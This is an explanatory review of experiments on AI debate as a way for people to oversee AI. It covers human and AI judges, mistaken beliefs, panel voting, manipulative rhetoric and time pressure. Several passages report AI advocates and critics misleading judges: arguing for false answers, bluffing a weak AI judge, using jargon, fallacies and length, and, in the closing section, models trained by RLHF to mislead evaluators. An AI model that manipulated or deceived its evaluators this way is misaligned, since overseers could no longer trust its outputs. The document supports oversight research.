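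In another test, they trained one critic to classify solutions as right or wrong and another to convince the judge of the correct verdict. The first learned to classify solutions well, but the second improved only slowly, so recognizing the correct verdict was easier to learn than convincing the judge of it.

### What stand-in judges can tell us about people

Training a model takes far more verdicts than people could easily provide, so stand-in judges are the practical way to study how advocates adapt to a judge. They can reveal a flaw in the rules, such as rewarding a critic only for attacking. They are much less useful for estimating how accurate people would be or predicting which tricks would fool them.

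Carro and colleagues gave human and AI judges debates on the same scientific and technological topics. The people became more accurate after reading them, but the AI judges mostly did not. One reason is that the AI judges already knew more. Five commercial models, given no instructions about what to believe, were right 85% to 93% of the time before the debate, compared with 41% for the people. By design, about half of the people held a mistaken belief about the topic, so the comparison exaggerates the difference in knowledge. Even so, a model that already knows most of the answers is a poor substitute for a lay judge. Rein saw the same problem in code, where a useful substitute would have to reason like an intelligent person who knows nothing about programming.

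AI judges also make different mistakes than people. A person would probably notice a maths solution that claimed to speak for the judge, though a model does not get bored after the twentieth debate. An AI judge usually comes from the same family of models as the advocates, so it is more likely than a person to share their blind spots. Stronger advocates also swayed AI judges in a test in a legal setting.

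Kenton and colleagues accept that people supervising a far more capable AI may fail in different ways from a small model supervising a larger one. But they also suggest that developers may use each generation of models to judge the next. If so, experiments with AI judges would study the arrangement developers actually use. People would then have to decide whether to trust the AI judge, and they might be no better able to check its verdicts than the original answers.

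## Judges with mistaken beliefs, alone and in panels

The judges of the story debates began with no opinion about the answer, but people who supervise AI will often have one, and it may be wrong. Two experiments have tested whether debate corrects such judges, a question Irving and Askell raised. One of the experiments also tested whether several judges do better than one.

### Mainstream and sceptical judges

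In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people with either mainstream or sceptical views judged factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Each person judged several claims with the help of AI advocates, in either debate or consultancy.

Debate beat consultancy by 4% to 10% across the two topics. On the COVID-19 claims, its advantage was 15.2% among judges with mainstream views and 4.7% among sceptics. This is weak evidence that debate mainly helps people who already trust the scientific consensus, because the test for whether the two groups gained differently gave p = 0.13. Mainstream judges' odds of being right were 0.70 times the sceptics' after a consultancy and 1.10 times after a debate, though chance could explain either ratio. Mainstream judges may have gained more from debate only because they had done worse with a single advocate.

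The advocates mostly argued about evidence. Two AI models that rated the transcripts found conflicting evidence in about two-thirds of the debates and about half of the consultancies. Attempts to build rapport or tell stories were rare, so the judges faced little open manipulation.

### Debates about unfamiliar inventions

Most participants in the COVID-19 experiment had already heard years of argument about the subject. Carro and colleagues instead chose ten scientific and technological topics that laypeople know only vaguely, such as nuclear fusion, quantum computers and black holes. For each topic they wrote ten pairs of specific statements, one true and one false. They recruited about 690 people online and kept 507 responses after excluding participants who failed an attention check or finished too quickly.

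Each participant first answered a general question, such as whether anyone has built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. The researchers used the answers to ensure that roughly half of the judges in each experiment held a mistaken general belief. The participant then chose between two specific statements and gave a confidence rating. In the aircraft example, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that the country funded research but gave up because the idea was not viable. After a debate or a consultancy, the participant chose again.

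Claude Opus 4.5 played all the advocates, who had three turns of at most 100 words. Each advocate had to argue from the general belief behind its statement, so the one with the false statement had to deny that working supersonic airliners existed. "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist," it argued, while its opponent described Concorde. No software checked either side's facts, and the participants had agreed not to look anything up. The description could remind judges who had heard of Concorde, but anyone else had to decide which advocate to believe.

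Of the 92 people who judged a debate alone, 38 (41.3%) chose the true statement beforehand and 53 (57.6%) chose it afterwards. Of the 80 who took part in a consultancy, 41 (51.3%) chose it beforehand and 39 (48.8%) afterwards.

Consultancy changed more judges' minds than debate did, but about as often away from the truth as toward it. Of the 80 judges in consultancy, 34 switched, 16 toward the truth and 18 away from it. Of the 92 in debate, 23 switched, 19 of them toward the truth. Consultancy also raised average confidence more, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, while debate raised it from 58 to 68. Zero on this scale meant "not at all confident", so the ratings are not probabilities and we can't measure overconfidence by subtracting accuracy from them. Still, it is a bad sign that consultancy raised confidence by 16 points without raising accuracy.

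The debate judges started about 10 points less accurate than the consultancy judges, which makes the two procedures harder to compare. The debate judges' final accuracy was 8.9 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from about −6 to +24. Their change in accuracy was 18.8 points higher, with an interval from about 2 to 36. The second comparison favours debate more clearly, but judges who start lower have more room to improve.

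### Is 57.6% better than guessing?

With 92 judges, the 95% confidence interval around 57.6% runs from about 47% to 67%. The judges gave 53 correct verdicts, and guessing would have produced about 46. This result alone therefore does not show that judges who have read a debate do better than chance.

The evidence for the improvement is stronger than the evidence for the final level. Carro and colleagues report p = 0.028 for the improvement after correcting for multiple comparisons. Of the 23 switches, 19 went toward the truth. More of the switching judges began wrong than right, so some improvement would have occurred even if they had merely guessed again, but we would then expect only about 13 or 14 switches toward the truth.

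Two of the other experiments can serve as a further check because people's first verdicts after the debate come from the same procedure. In both, people judged a debate alone before discussing it with others. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Carro and colleagues published.

| What came after the debate | Judges | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
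| Nothing | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
| Discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |
| All three combined | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% | 58 | 25 |

The combined accuracy was 58.6%, with an interval from about 53% to 64%, which is above chance. The interval assumes that the verdicts are independent, but they concern only ten topics, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger. The average gain was 10 points, less than the headline group's, because that group started lowest and improved most. Debate seems to help people with mistaken beliefs, but four in ten verdicts were still wrong.

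Among the 92, judges with a mistaken general belief improved by 24.4 points and those with a correct one by 8.5. This seems to contradict the COVID-19 results, where mainstream judges gained more, but the mistaken judges also had more errors to correct. They began with 36 wrong answers and corrected 13, while the others began with 18 and corrected 6, so both groups corrected about a third of their errors.

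The two studies also measured gains differently. The COVID-19 study compared debate with consultancy. Comparing Carro and colleagues' final accuracies in the same way gives debate an advantage of 11.9 points for judges with the correct general belief and 10.1 for those with the mistaken one. Neither study gives good reason to think that debate works only for people who are already right. Even so, judges who started with the mistaken belief were right only 44% of the time after the debate.

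Carro and colleagues also asked whether a corrected belief carries over to related questions. Another 89 people read a debate and then judged a different statement on the same topic. After the debate about the flight ban, for instance, they were asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as judges who answered about the claim they had seen debated. But the interval for the difference runs from −15 to +13 points, so the study could have missed a considerable drop in the benefit.

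### Keeping only the confident verdicts

If judges know when they are likely to be right, a developer can discard the verdicts they are unsure about. Carro and colleagues tested this on a pooled set of verdicts given after debates. Accuracy was 61.3% for the whole set, 74.0% for verdicts with a confidence of at least 75, and 75.0% for those with a confidence of at least 85, which made up 27.6% of the set.

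These percentages are consistent with a pool of 217 verdicts. The strictest filter kept 60 of them, and 45 of those were right, so the 95% confidence interval around 75.0% runs from about 63% to 84%. A pool of 217 also seems to exclude the experiment with AI discussion partners, where debate helped least.

The verdicts that the strictest filter rejected were right about 56% of the time, so confidence did help predict accuracy. But a developer who wanted 100 usable verdicts would need about 360 judges, and a quarter of those 100 verdicts would still be wrong. Confident verdicts may also come disproportionately from the easier questions, which would leave the developer with little training signal on the hard ones.

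The judges of the story debates did much better. They reported at least 75% confidence in two-thirds of their verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were correct. Khan and colleagues also found that judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy at every confidence cut-off. Their judges had practised giving calibrated probabilities and could rely on verified quotations. Carro and colleagues' judges had neither advantage, and many held a mistaken belief that could make them confident for the wrong reason.

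### Majority voting and shared errors

Another way to get more from imperfect judges is to have several judge the same debate and take a vote. Suppose each of three judges is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. All three are right with probability *p*³, and exactly two are right with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*). The majority is right in either case, so its accuracy is the sum of the two:

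*p*²(3 − 2*p*).

| Accuracy of each judge | Majority of three | Majority of seven |
|---|---|---|
| 41.3% | 37% | 32% |
| 57.6% | 61% | 66% |
| 80.0% | 90% | 97% |

If each judge is right more than half of the time, adding judges brings the majority vote closer to always being right, a result known as the Condorcet jury theorem. Adding judges brings the vote closer to always being wrong if each is right less than half of the time. The judges in Carro and colleagues' headline group were right less than half of the time before the debate and apparently slightly more than half of the time after it.

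The theorem assumes that the judges' errors are independent. Suppose three judges each answer two-thirds of all questions correctly. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 74% of the time. If all three fail on the same third of the questions, so does the majority, and accuracy stays at 67%. If each fails on a different third, two of them are right about every question, so the majority is always right. How much a panel gains therefore depends on both how accurate its members are and whether they make different mistakes.

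People who hear the same debate will often make the same mistakes. An average accuracy of 57.6% could mean that judges are right 80% of the time on 60% of the questions, and 24% of the time on the other 40%, where a common misconception or a clever argument misleads them. A majority vote of three judges would then be right 59.6% of the time, compared with 61% if their mistakes were independent. Adding more judges would leave accuracy close to 60%, because a large panel would get nearly all of the misleading questions wrong.

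Training could make this worse. If the advocates learned to find misleading arguments for 60% of the questions instead of 40%, accuracy would fall to 46.4% for a single judge, 44.5% for a panel of three, and 40% for a very large panel. The panel would then be easier to exploit than a single judge. This is why one proposal for limiting judge hacking is to use diverse juries, whose members don't all share the same weakness.

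### Votes from 72 panels

Carro and colleagues tested voting with simulated panels. They took verdicts that people had given separately after reading the same debate, arranged them into 72 groups of three, and counted the votes. The majority was right in 31 groups (43.1%) before the debate and in 45 (62.5%) afterwards.

Carro and colleagues also weighted each vote by the judge's confidence. If two judges choose the false answer with confidence 40 and 30, and the third chooses the true one with confidence 90, the true answer wins by 90 to 70. Under this rule, the panels were right in 33 of 72 cases (45.8%) before the debate and 47 (65.3%) afterwards. They describe confidence-weighted voting as their best procedure for people, but it beat simple voting by just two panels. It also means that an advocate who makes one judge very confident can win even if the other two doubtfully choose the other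 answer.

The gain of 19.4 points overstates what voting contributes. Among the 216 people in these panels, 43 switched to the right answer and 15 to the wrong one, a net gain of 13 points. The rest comes from amplification, which can lower a panel's starting accuracy and raise its final accuracy. Comparing final accuracy is fairer. The panels' 62.5% is about 4 points above the 58.6% for all 324 judges counted individually, and slightly below the 63.0% for individuals in the experiment with human discussion.

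Three independent judges who were each right 58.6% of the time would produce a correct majority in 62.8% of cases, almost exactly the observed figure. But with only 72 panels, the interval runs from about 51% to 73%, so the result is consistent with the judges sharing many errors, few, or none.

The membership of the panel mattered more than the voting rule. After the debate, panels where most members had started with the correct general belief were right in 30 of 36 cases, compared with 15 of 36 for panels where most had started with the mistaken one. Carro and colleagues open their paper with a trial lawyers' maxim that cases are won or lost in jury selection. A developer who supervises a system on questions with unknown answers can't select judges who hold the right belief, so the result for panels with mistaken majorities is the more important warning.

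### Discussion among judges

Discussion might let a judge who noticed a decisive point explain it to the others, whereas a vote only combines the opinions they already hold. After 127 people had read a debate and given their verdicts, Carro and colleagues put them into online chat rooms of two to four judges. Each room also had a coordinator from the research team, who encouraged everyone to take part and ended the discussion after 3 to 10 minutes. The judges did not have to agree.

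Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Only 13 people changed their answers, 6 to the right one and 7 to the wrong one, but average confidence rose from 66 to 71. As in consultancy, people became more confident but not more accurate, so a developer who filtered verdicts by confidence would do better to record confidence before the judges talk.

In the other version, 105 people each joined a discussion with two AI models, one assigned to argue for each statement, without learning that their partners were AI. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a gain of three verdicts that could easily be due to chance. Their confidence rose by 5 points.

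Juries seem to change course almost as rarely. In the research behind *The American Jury*, Kalven and Zeisel reconstructed how jurors had voted on their first ballot. Where there was an initial majority, it prevailed in roughly nine juries out of ten. This suggests that the minority usually gives way during deliberation. It doesn't prove that social pressure decides verdicts, because the evidence that convinced the majority may later convince the rest. Neither this pattern nor a jury's agreement with the trial judge shows that the majority is right.

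In principle, discussion could do much better than voting. If one correct judge could always convince the others, a panel of three would fail only when all three began wrong, and its accuracy would be 1 − (1 − *p*)³. For judges who are right 41.3% of the time, that is 80%, compared with 37% for a majority vote. A group may come close to this on a puzzle whose solution is obvious once someone explains it. This is less likely when nobody present can prove who is right, as is usual for lay judges with a skill gap.

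Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, used models of this kind to ask whether groups are more biased than individuals. They concluded that the answer depends on the group's size, the kind and strength of its members' bias, and above all how the group turns individual opinions into a decision. A group that follows its majority tends to amplify a bias that most members share, while a group that recognizes a correct argument from a single member can remove the bias. Discussion in the chat rooms did not noticeably amplify or remove bias, perhaps because so few people changed their minds.

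Carro and colleagues cite an experiment by Navajas and colleagues in which small groups improved their collective judgments after talking for one minute. But most research on the wisdom of crowds concerns numerical estimates and forecasts, where one person's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. When judges choose between two answers, only one answer is wrong, so one judge's error can be offset only by other judges choosing correctly.

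### Panels of AI judges

Carro and colleagues also ran panels of three and seven AI judges. Because the models already knew most of the answers, the researchers instructed each one to hold either the correct or the mistaken general belief. The panels of three were split two to one, and the panels of seven were split four to three.

The instructions had a strong effect. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged alone with a correct belief, its accuracy rose during the debate from 91% to 93%, and with a mistaken belief it fell from 13% to 8%. People had moved toward the truth in both groups. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro also improved with either belief, so not all AI judges get worse when they start with a mistaken one. Sonnet's decline may reflect following instructions more than resisting the debaters' arguments, because the models were told to answer from the assigned perspective, though also to revise it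 if the debate gave them good reason.

Voting by three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 raised accuracy from 50.5% to 53.8%, which was not a statistically significant gain. Panels with a mistaken majority were right 12% of the time both before and after the debate. Panels of seven judges did not do significantly better than panels of three. These results are expected from the arithmetic of voting when most judges share both a model and a mistaken belief.

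Some smaller models shared a different error, a strong preference for whichever argument came first. Without any assigned belief, Gemma-3-4B was right 67.7% of the time when the true side's argument came first and 27.3% when it came second. A panel of identical copies would repeat this error whatever its size. A developer can easily correct for the preference by showing half of the panel the arguments in the opposite order, but would only know to do so after testing for it.

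Confidence also failed to identify the right answers when AI judges held the mistaken belief. Filtering answers or weighting votes by confidence works only if right answers tend to be given with more confidence than wrong ones. Among AI judges with the correct belief, a randomly chosen right answer had more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 83% to 89% of the time, compared with only 10% to 37% among those with the mistaken belief. Carro and colleagues did not report the same comparison for people, but the AI result is a reason to doubt that confidence filtering would work on a question most judges misunderstand.

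Requiring the three judges to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Almost all of the loss came from panels whose majority held the correct belief, where accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. However, Carro and colleagues counted as wrong the roughly 4% of panels that failed to agree. Those panels may account for up to 16 of the 24 that went from right to wrong. A developer could discard those cases, which would be much less harmful than training on false verdicts.

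As on human juries, judges in the minority were the most likely to switch sides. In panels of three, 25% of minority judges switched during an open discussion, compared with 8% of majority judges. When the panel had to agree, 54% of minority judges switched, compared with 5% of majority judges. Carro and colleagues also report that, in open discussion, judges who were alone in holding the correct belief switched more often than those who were alone in holding the mistaken one (25.8% compared with 17.7%). They suggest that false positions may have been more persuasive, which would count against the premise of debate. But the difference is not statistically significant, and the participants were judges acting out assigned beliefs rather than advocates trying to win.

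Discussion clearly improved accuracy only in diverse panels. Carro and colleagues built mixed panels from five models and gave each judge a demographic description. In mixed panels of seven, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, while in panels of identical judges accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. Judges in the minority on mixed panels also held out more often when they were correct than when they were mistaken.

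Part of the benefit may have come from knowledge instead of diversity. The mixed panels were already about 11 points more accurate before the debate, apparently because some members followed the mistaken instruction less faithfully. Their accuracy dipped slightly after the debate, and after the discussion it was only 3 points higher than at the start. Carro and colleagues changed the models and the demographic descriptions together, so we can't tell which of the two helped. They also did not test voting by mixed panels, where differences between judges' errors should help most directly.

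## Debates in which one side argues manipulatively

The advocates that people judged in the previous experiments tried to win, but nobody told them to exploit particular weaknesses in human judgment. Liu and colleagues told one advocate in each debate to do this and measured how many verdicts changed.

### Detective stories with a known culprit

Liu and colleagues had AI advocates argue about who was guilty in four short detective stories. The true side accused the culprit, and the false side accused the innocent suspect whom readers had suspected most. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears from a bedroom during a party. The true side accused a guest whose pointed heels leave marks in carpets, and the false side accused a colonel whose baggy suit has large pockets.

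The two sides retold the events, argued their cases and then rebutted each other. After producing a plain version of each debate, the researchers rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to use one of four techniques:

- Anchoring means returning to one early point and treating it as the standard for weighing everything else.
- Fallacies are faulty inferences, such as a false choice between two explanations.
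- Jargon describes ordinary facts in legal or forensic terms.
- Length means making the case longer, which the researchers did by adding a second reason.

The researchers used 64 manipulated debates and 4 plain ones. They gave each technique to the true side in half of the manipulated debates and to the false side in the other half. They recruited 400 people online and kept the verdicts of 369. Each person judged one debate without reading the story, and earned a 50-cent bonus for choosing the side that accused the culprit.

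This balance makes it possible to measure persuasion separately from correctness. A judge who ignored a technique would choose the side using it about half the time, however easy or hard the story was. If judges choose that side more often than that, the technique has persuaded them.

### The effect on verdicts

Judges chose the side that argued manipulatively in 58.6% of the debates, a persuasive shift of 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The table shows how often they identified which side was manipulative. The last two figures are calculated from the totals that Liu and colleagues published.

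| Who argued manipulatively | Verdicts for the true side |
|---|---|
| Neither side | 51% |
| Only the true side | about 60% |
| Only the false side | about 43% |

Average accuracy across all the manipulated debates was 52%, almost the same as in the plain ones, so the average hides the effect.

No single technique had a statistically significant effect. The estimates were 11.1 points for length, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies, but only about 75 people judged each technique. The experiment therefore shows that the techniques worked as a group, but not which ones worked. Length came closest to significance, but part of its effect may not be manipulation, because a sensible judge should give some weight to a second reason.

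The 51% accuracy in plain debates is worrying because judges did no better than guessing even without manipulation. Khan and colleagues' judges, who had verified quotations to rely on, were right 88% of the time. Rhetoric probably has more influence when the evidence leaves a judge undecided. In Liu and colleagues' statistical model, a technique multiplies the odds of choosing a side by 1.44, which raises a 50% chance to 59%. The same multiplier would raise a 10% chance of choosing a false answer to 14%.

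### Speaking order

Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the plain debates, the figures were 75% and 32%. At face value, speaking first helped an advocate more than any of the four techniques did.

However, Liu and colleagues had the true side speak first in every version of two stories and second in every version of the other two, so the first pair may simply have been easier to judge. Among the 242 judges whose written explanations the researchers analysed, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the stories where the true side spoke first, and 51% and 29% in the other two.

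Some evidence suggests that difficulty doesn't explain the whole difference. On the website that published the stories, each pair had one story in which readers accused the culprit at least five times as often as the rival, and one in which the two counts were much closer. Six AI judges also did slightly better on the plain debates in which the true side spoke second. But the website's readers saw the full stories, and AI judges make different mistakes from people, so we don't know how much of the difference was due to speaking order.

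The 8.6-point shift doesn't have this problem, because each side of each story used the techniques equally often. But the techniques seem to have helped only the second speaker. First speakers won 71% of plain debates and 67% of those in which they argued manipulatively, while second speakers won 29% and 50%, respectively. This pattern could partly be chance, since there were only 72 verdicts on plain debates, but it is a reason not to assume that a technique adds 8.6 points wherever an advocate uses it.

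Research on courts does not settle whether it is better to go first or last. According to *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, most studies of evidence order find that later evidence has more influence. But in *Witnesses and Their Testimony* (Pennington, 1982), an experiment that kept the structure of a criminal trial, mock jurors convicted most often when the strongest prosecution witnesses came first. AI models that debate one another to reach a joint answer also favour the first speaker. In *When Order Matters* (2026), groups were less accurate when their strongest member spoke last than when it spoke first. As with the AI panels that favoured the first argument, a developer could reverse the order for half of the judges, which would also allow the developer to measure the effect properly.

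### Noticing the manipulation

After the verdict, Liu and colleagues asked the judges whether they had noticed any biased debating. Of those who had read a manipulated debate, 55% said yes, but so did 49% of those who had read a plain one. Only 30% correctly named the manipulated side, and 11% also named the technique.

The 30% of judges who correctly identified the manipulative side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges (p = .014). Perhaps noticing the manipulation helped them resist it. But they identified it after giving their verdicts, and people who have just rejected an argument may be more inclined to call it biased.

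Judges who spotted the manipulative side were no more accurate than the other judges (52% versus 51%). That side argued for the correct answer in half of the debates, so distrusting it could lead a judge away from the right answer as easily as toward it. A judge therefore can't identify the correct answer just from a warning that one advocate is arguing manipulatively.

Confidence and familiarity with the manipulative technique did not protect judges either. Those who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time, and confident judges were slightly more likely to have chosen the manipulated side. Keeping only the confident verdicts, which raised accuracy in Carro and colleagues' debates, would not have helped here. Judges who said they were familiar with the technique in their debate were as likely as everyone else to choose the side that used it.

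Judges who explained their verdict by citing physical evidence were right 77% of the time (43 of 56), compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. Most of this difference comes from the necklace story, where 29 of the 34 judges who cited physical evidence were right. The main physical clue in that story, the heel marks, pointed to the culprit, so citing it often just meant accepting the true side's argument. In the missing quarterback story, judges who cited physical evidence did somewhat worse than the others.

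Paying attention to physical evidence didn't remove the effect of the techniques, and an advocate can present such evidence manipulatively too. In debates where one side argued manipulatively, judges who cited physical evidence chose that side 69% of the time, compared with 62% for all judges who gave an explanation.

### Selected debates and a silent opponent

Before showing the manipulated debates to people, Liu and colleagues tested them on the six AI judges. They kept a debate only if at least one judge moved toward the manipulated side and none moved away, and regenerated it otherwise. The 8.6 points therefore overstate the effect of a typical attempt at these techniques. But training an advocate also selects for arguments that win, over far more attempts, so the selected debates may better indicate how a trained advocate would argue than unselected ones would.

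The opponent was less realistic because its turns were identical to those in the plain debate, so it never translated the jargon or pointed out a fallacy. Irving and colleagues' argument for debate depends on the opponent doing that. The experiment shows that judges remain vulnerable when they only hear another side, but it doesn't show how they would respond to an opponent that exposed the technique.

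The advocates also used the techniques because the researchers told them to, so the study doesn't show whether training against human judges would produce the same behaviour, although the critic that Kenton and colleagues trained against a weak AI judge did learn to bluff. The study used only four stories, and the interval around 8.6 reflects variation among judges, so the results may not carry over to other detective stories, let alone to scientific disputes.

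### Jargon, length and fluency in other experiments

Other researchers have studied similar techniques outside debates, with larger samples. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo ran nine experiments with 6,698 people. They compared complete explanations, which give each step between cause and effect, with circular ones, which only restate what they should explain. For example, it is circular to say that some candy flashes when crushed because crushing it can produce visible light.

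In a study by Cruz and Lombrozo, adding jargon to circular explanations raised readers' satisfaction from 2.8 to 3.5 on the rating scale, but adding it to complete explanations had no detectable effect. Replacing plain words with jargon in a complete explanation lowered satisfaction from 4.4 to 4.0. Invented jargon also made circular explanations more satisfying, so readers could not have been learning anything from the terms. Cruz and Lombrozo conclude that people assume the jargon fills the gap in the explanation.

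If the same is true in debates, jargon should help the false side more, because a false answer is more likely to have a gap that jargon can hide. Liu and colleagues had too few judges to test this for jargon alone. Complete explanations in plain words were still rated higher than circular ones with jargon, which is somewhat encouraging for honest advocates.

Jargon may also influence judgments in ways its user did not intend. In an experiment by Olivia Bullock, more than 1,000 people read expert testimony about financial fraud in either technical or ordinary language. Those who read the technical version found it harder to process and were more likely to convict. Braccia (2026), in *You Mean He Ran Away From the Car?*, reports Bullock's explanation that jurors may blame the defendant for discomfort caused by the language. But the plain version replaced "fraudulent conveyances" with "debt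 transfers", which doesn't mention fraud, so difficulty alone may not explain the difference in verdicts. Technical testimony also affected Cooper and colleagues' mock jurors, but the effect depended on the expert's credentials.

A scientific appearance can also make false claims more credible. *Alternative science against the corrupt elites?* reports an experiment with 900 Singaporeans in which a formal tone and made-up statistics made false health claims somewhat more credible (by 0.38 standard deviations). The researchers changed several features together, so they can't say which one mattered. Accusing the authorities of censorship made the claims less credible, so dramatic rhetoric can backfire.

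The evidence on length is more consistent. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), people read an AI system's explanation and estimated the chance that its answer was correct. Longer explanations raised their confidence even though the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. The models are now old, but the finding is about the readers. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a small qualitative study, evaluators also rewarded AI answers that were dense and had many references, even when the references were doubtful. These results fit Parrish and colleagues' finding that longer arguments won more verdicts. They also fit the link between claim density and persuasion.

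Fluent presentation can also increase trust without changing the content. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* describes two experiments in which 1,222 people received the same information from a chatbot, a voice assistant or an online encyclopedia. They found it more credible in conversational form, although the information on half of the topics contained errors or contradictions. The effect of polished prose is less clear. Readers in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) tended to prefer AI-improved scientific text for its clarity, but they disagreed about whether it was more trustworthy than the human original.

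People can recognize bad reasoning when asked about it. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), fallacies affected people's ratings of a comment's logic much more than their confidence in those ratings. A judge might therefore notice that an argument is weak without feeling any less sure of their assessment.

### Manipulation on both sides

If both advocates used equally effective techniques, the effects might still not cancel out. Liu and colleagues did not test this, but Cruz and Lombrozo's results suggest two possible reasons. Jargon might hide gaps in the false case while adding nothing to the true one. It also made complete explanations harder to understand, so heavy use by both sides could leave the judge knowing less about either case, even if neither advocate gained an advantage.

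An opponent that exposes the technique might do better. Cruz and Lombrozo asked some readers a follow-up question that they could answer only if the explanation was complete. After trying to answer it, readers were less satisfied with circular explanations that contained jargon, and the advantage of jargon shrank but did not disappear. Asking readers to write their own explanation had a similar effect. An honest advocate could ask the judge the same kind of question, so that the judge would have to attempt an answer instead of just reading the objection.

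A dishonest advocate can also accuse an honest opponent of hiding behind technical language. Many judges might believe the accusation, because about half of those who read Liu and colleagues' plain debates reported bias that the researchers had not added. An honest advocate would therefore do better to name the step missing from the opponent's argument than to complain about its style, because the judge can check the text for that step.

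## Evaluators with only minutes to decide

Judges need time to reread an argument and check it for missing steps, but people who rate AI answers often have very little. Wen, Zhong and colleagues note in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that companies train and advertise models using feedback from anonymous users who may spend about a minute on each judgment.

### Believing first and doubting later

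Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You can't not believe everything you read*, asked whether people can understand a false statement without believing it. In the first of three experiments, participants acted as trial judges and read two crime reports aloud as the text crawled across a screen. They knew that true statements were in black and false ones in red. The false statements made one crime sound worse and the other milder. Half of the participants also watched a stream of digits for the number 5 while they read the false statements. Everyone then recommended prison terms of up to 20 years.

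If participants had disregarded the red text, it would not have affected their sentences. *Do We Believe Everything We’re Told?* gives the average sentences in years:

| | False statements made the crime worse | False statements made the crime milder | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distracted | 11.15 | 5.83 | 5.32 |
| Not distracted | 7.03 | 6.03 | 1.00 |

Gilbert and colleagues explain this with Spinoza's idea that people believe a statement in the course of understanding it, and that rejecting it is a second step that takes effort. Someone who is busy or rushed may never get to the second step. On Descartes's rival view, people understand a statement first and then decide whether to accept it, so distraction should interfere with accepting truths as much as with rejecting falsehoods. In an earlier experiment by Gilbert, Krull and Malone, interruptions lowered people's success at identifying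 false statements from 55% to 35%, while their success with true statements went from 55% to 58%.

Watching for digits is a distraction, which is not quite the same as time pressure. Gilbert and colleagues used time pressure only in their third experiment, in which people received false information about a college student and then judged how much they liked the student. Like distracted participants, those under time pressure believed the false information and used it in their judgments.

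Later experiments have confirmed only part of this. Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018), in *The Power of the Truth Bias*, repeated the crime-report experiment twice with students in Brussels. In the first version, 74 participants heard true statements in one voice and false statements in another. In the second, 43 participants read the reports from a screen, much as in the original. In both, the false statements clearly affected people's judgments, but distraction made little difference to the size of the effect.

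These samples are small, though the original comparison involved only 35 people. Distracted participants in the second version also got only 18% of the digit trials right, so they may not have divided their attention as intended. But they remembered the reports less well than the others, which suggests the task did burden them.

For a judge, the replication is more worrying than the original result, because full attention did not protect people even from statements they had been warned were false. Pantazi and colleagues varied distraction, not time, so the replication doesn't show that extra time is useless. They also found signs that false statements mislead people less in a list of separate items than in a connected story, which is how advocates usually present their claims.

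However, people don't believe everything they read. Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, found that people mistook falsehoods for truths more often than truths for falsehoods when the statements were plausible, and did the opposite when they were implausible. Ford and Nadarevic (2025), in *Revisiting the Plausibility Effect in Remembering Truth and Falsity*, replicated the effect and found that it arose partly because plausibility influenced people's guesses about whether a statement had been labelled true or false. Doubting implausible claims gives a debate judge little protection, because an advocate with a false answer will choose claims that sound plausible.

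### Quick answers and second thoughts

Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, tested the effects of haste more directly. About 600 people judged 16 political headlines from social media, half of them false. For each headline, they had seven seconds to say whether it accurately described a real event, while remembering a pattern of five dots. They then saw the headline again and answered without a time limit or dots to remember. About 400 others answered only once, taking as long as they liked.

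With time to reconsider, people believed fewer false headlines, while their belief in true ones hardly changed. The published coefficients imply that reconsidering cut the odds of believing a false headline by about a third. Someone with a 30% chance of believing it at first would then have about a 23% chance. People corrected themselves whether or not the headline suited their politics, which counts against the theory that they use extra thought mainly to defend their own side. Because the time limit and the memory task always came together, we can't tell how much of the effect was due to haste alone.

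Rushed first answers also seem to have influenced later ones. For headlines that went against their politics, people who had first answered in a hurry ended up worse at telling true from false than people who had answered only once. The same happened with neutral headlines in a separate test with 623 people. Asking judges for a hasty opinion early in a debate may therefore make their final verdicts slightly worse.

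Time pressure does not strengthen every bias. Nadarevic, Schnuerch and Stegemann (2021) found that it does not increase people's tendency to find repeated statements more believable (the "truth effect").

Reconsidering a headline also helps partly because readers often know enough about the world to doubt a fabricated one. A lay judge with a skill gap may lack that knowledge. Even with 20 minutes for each question, participants in Recchia and colleagues' study could not improve on GPT-4's answers.

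### Training a model on people's approval

Wen and colleagues kept the evaluators' time fixed and changed the model instead, to test whether ordinary RLHF, with no instruction to deceive, makes a model's errors harder to spot.

In the reading task, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a QuALITY text and argued for it. The 35 evaluators were experienced readers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. They could see the text but had only three minutes to decide which answer was right. At 250 words a minute, they could read about 750 words of a text several thousand words long. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

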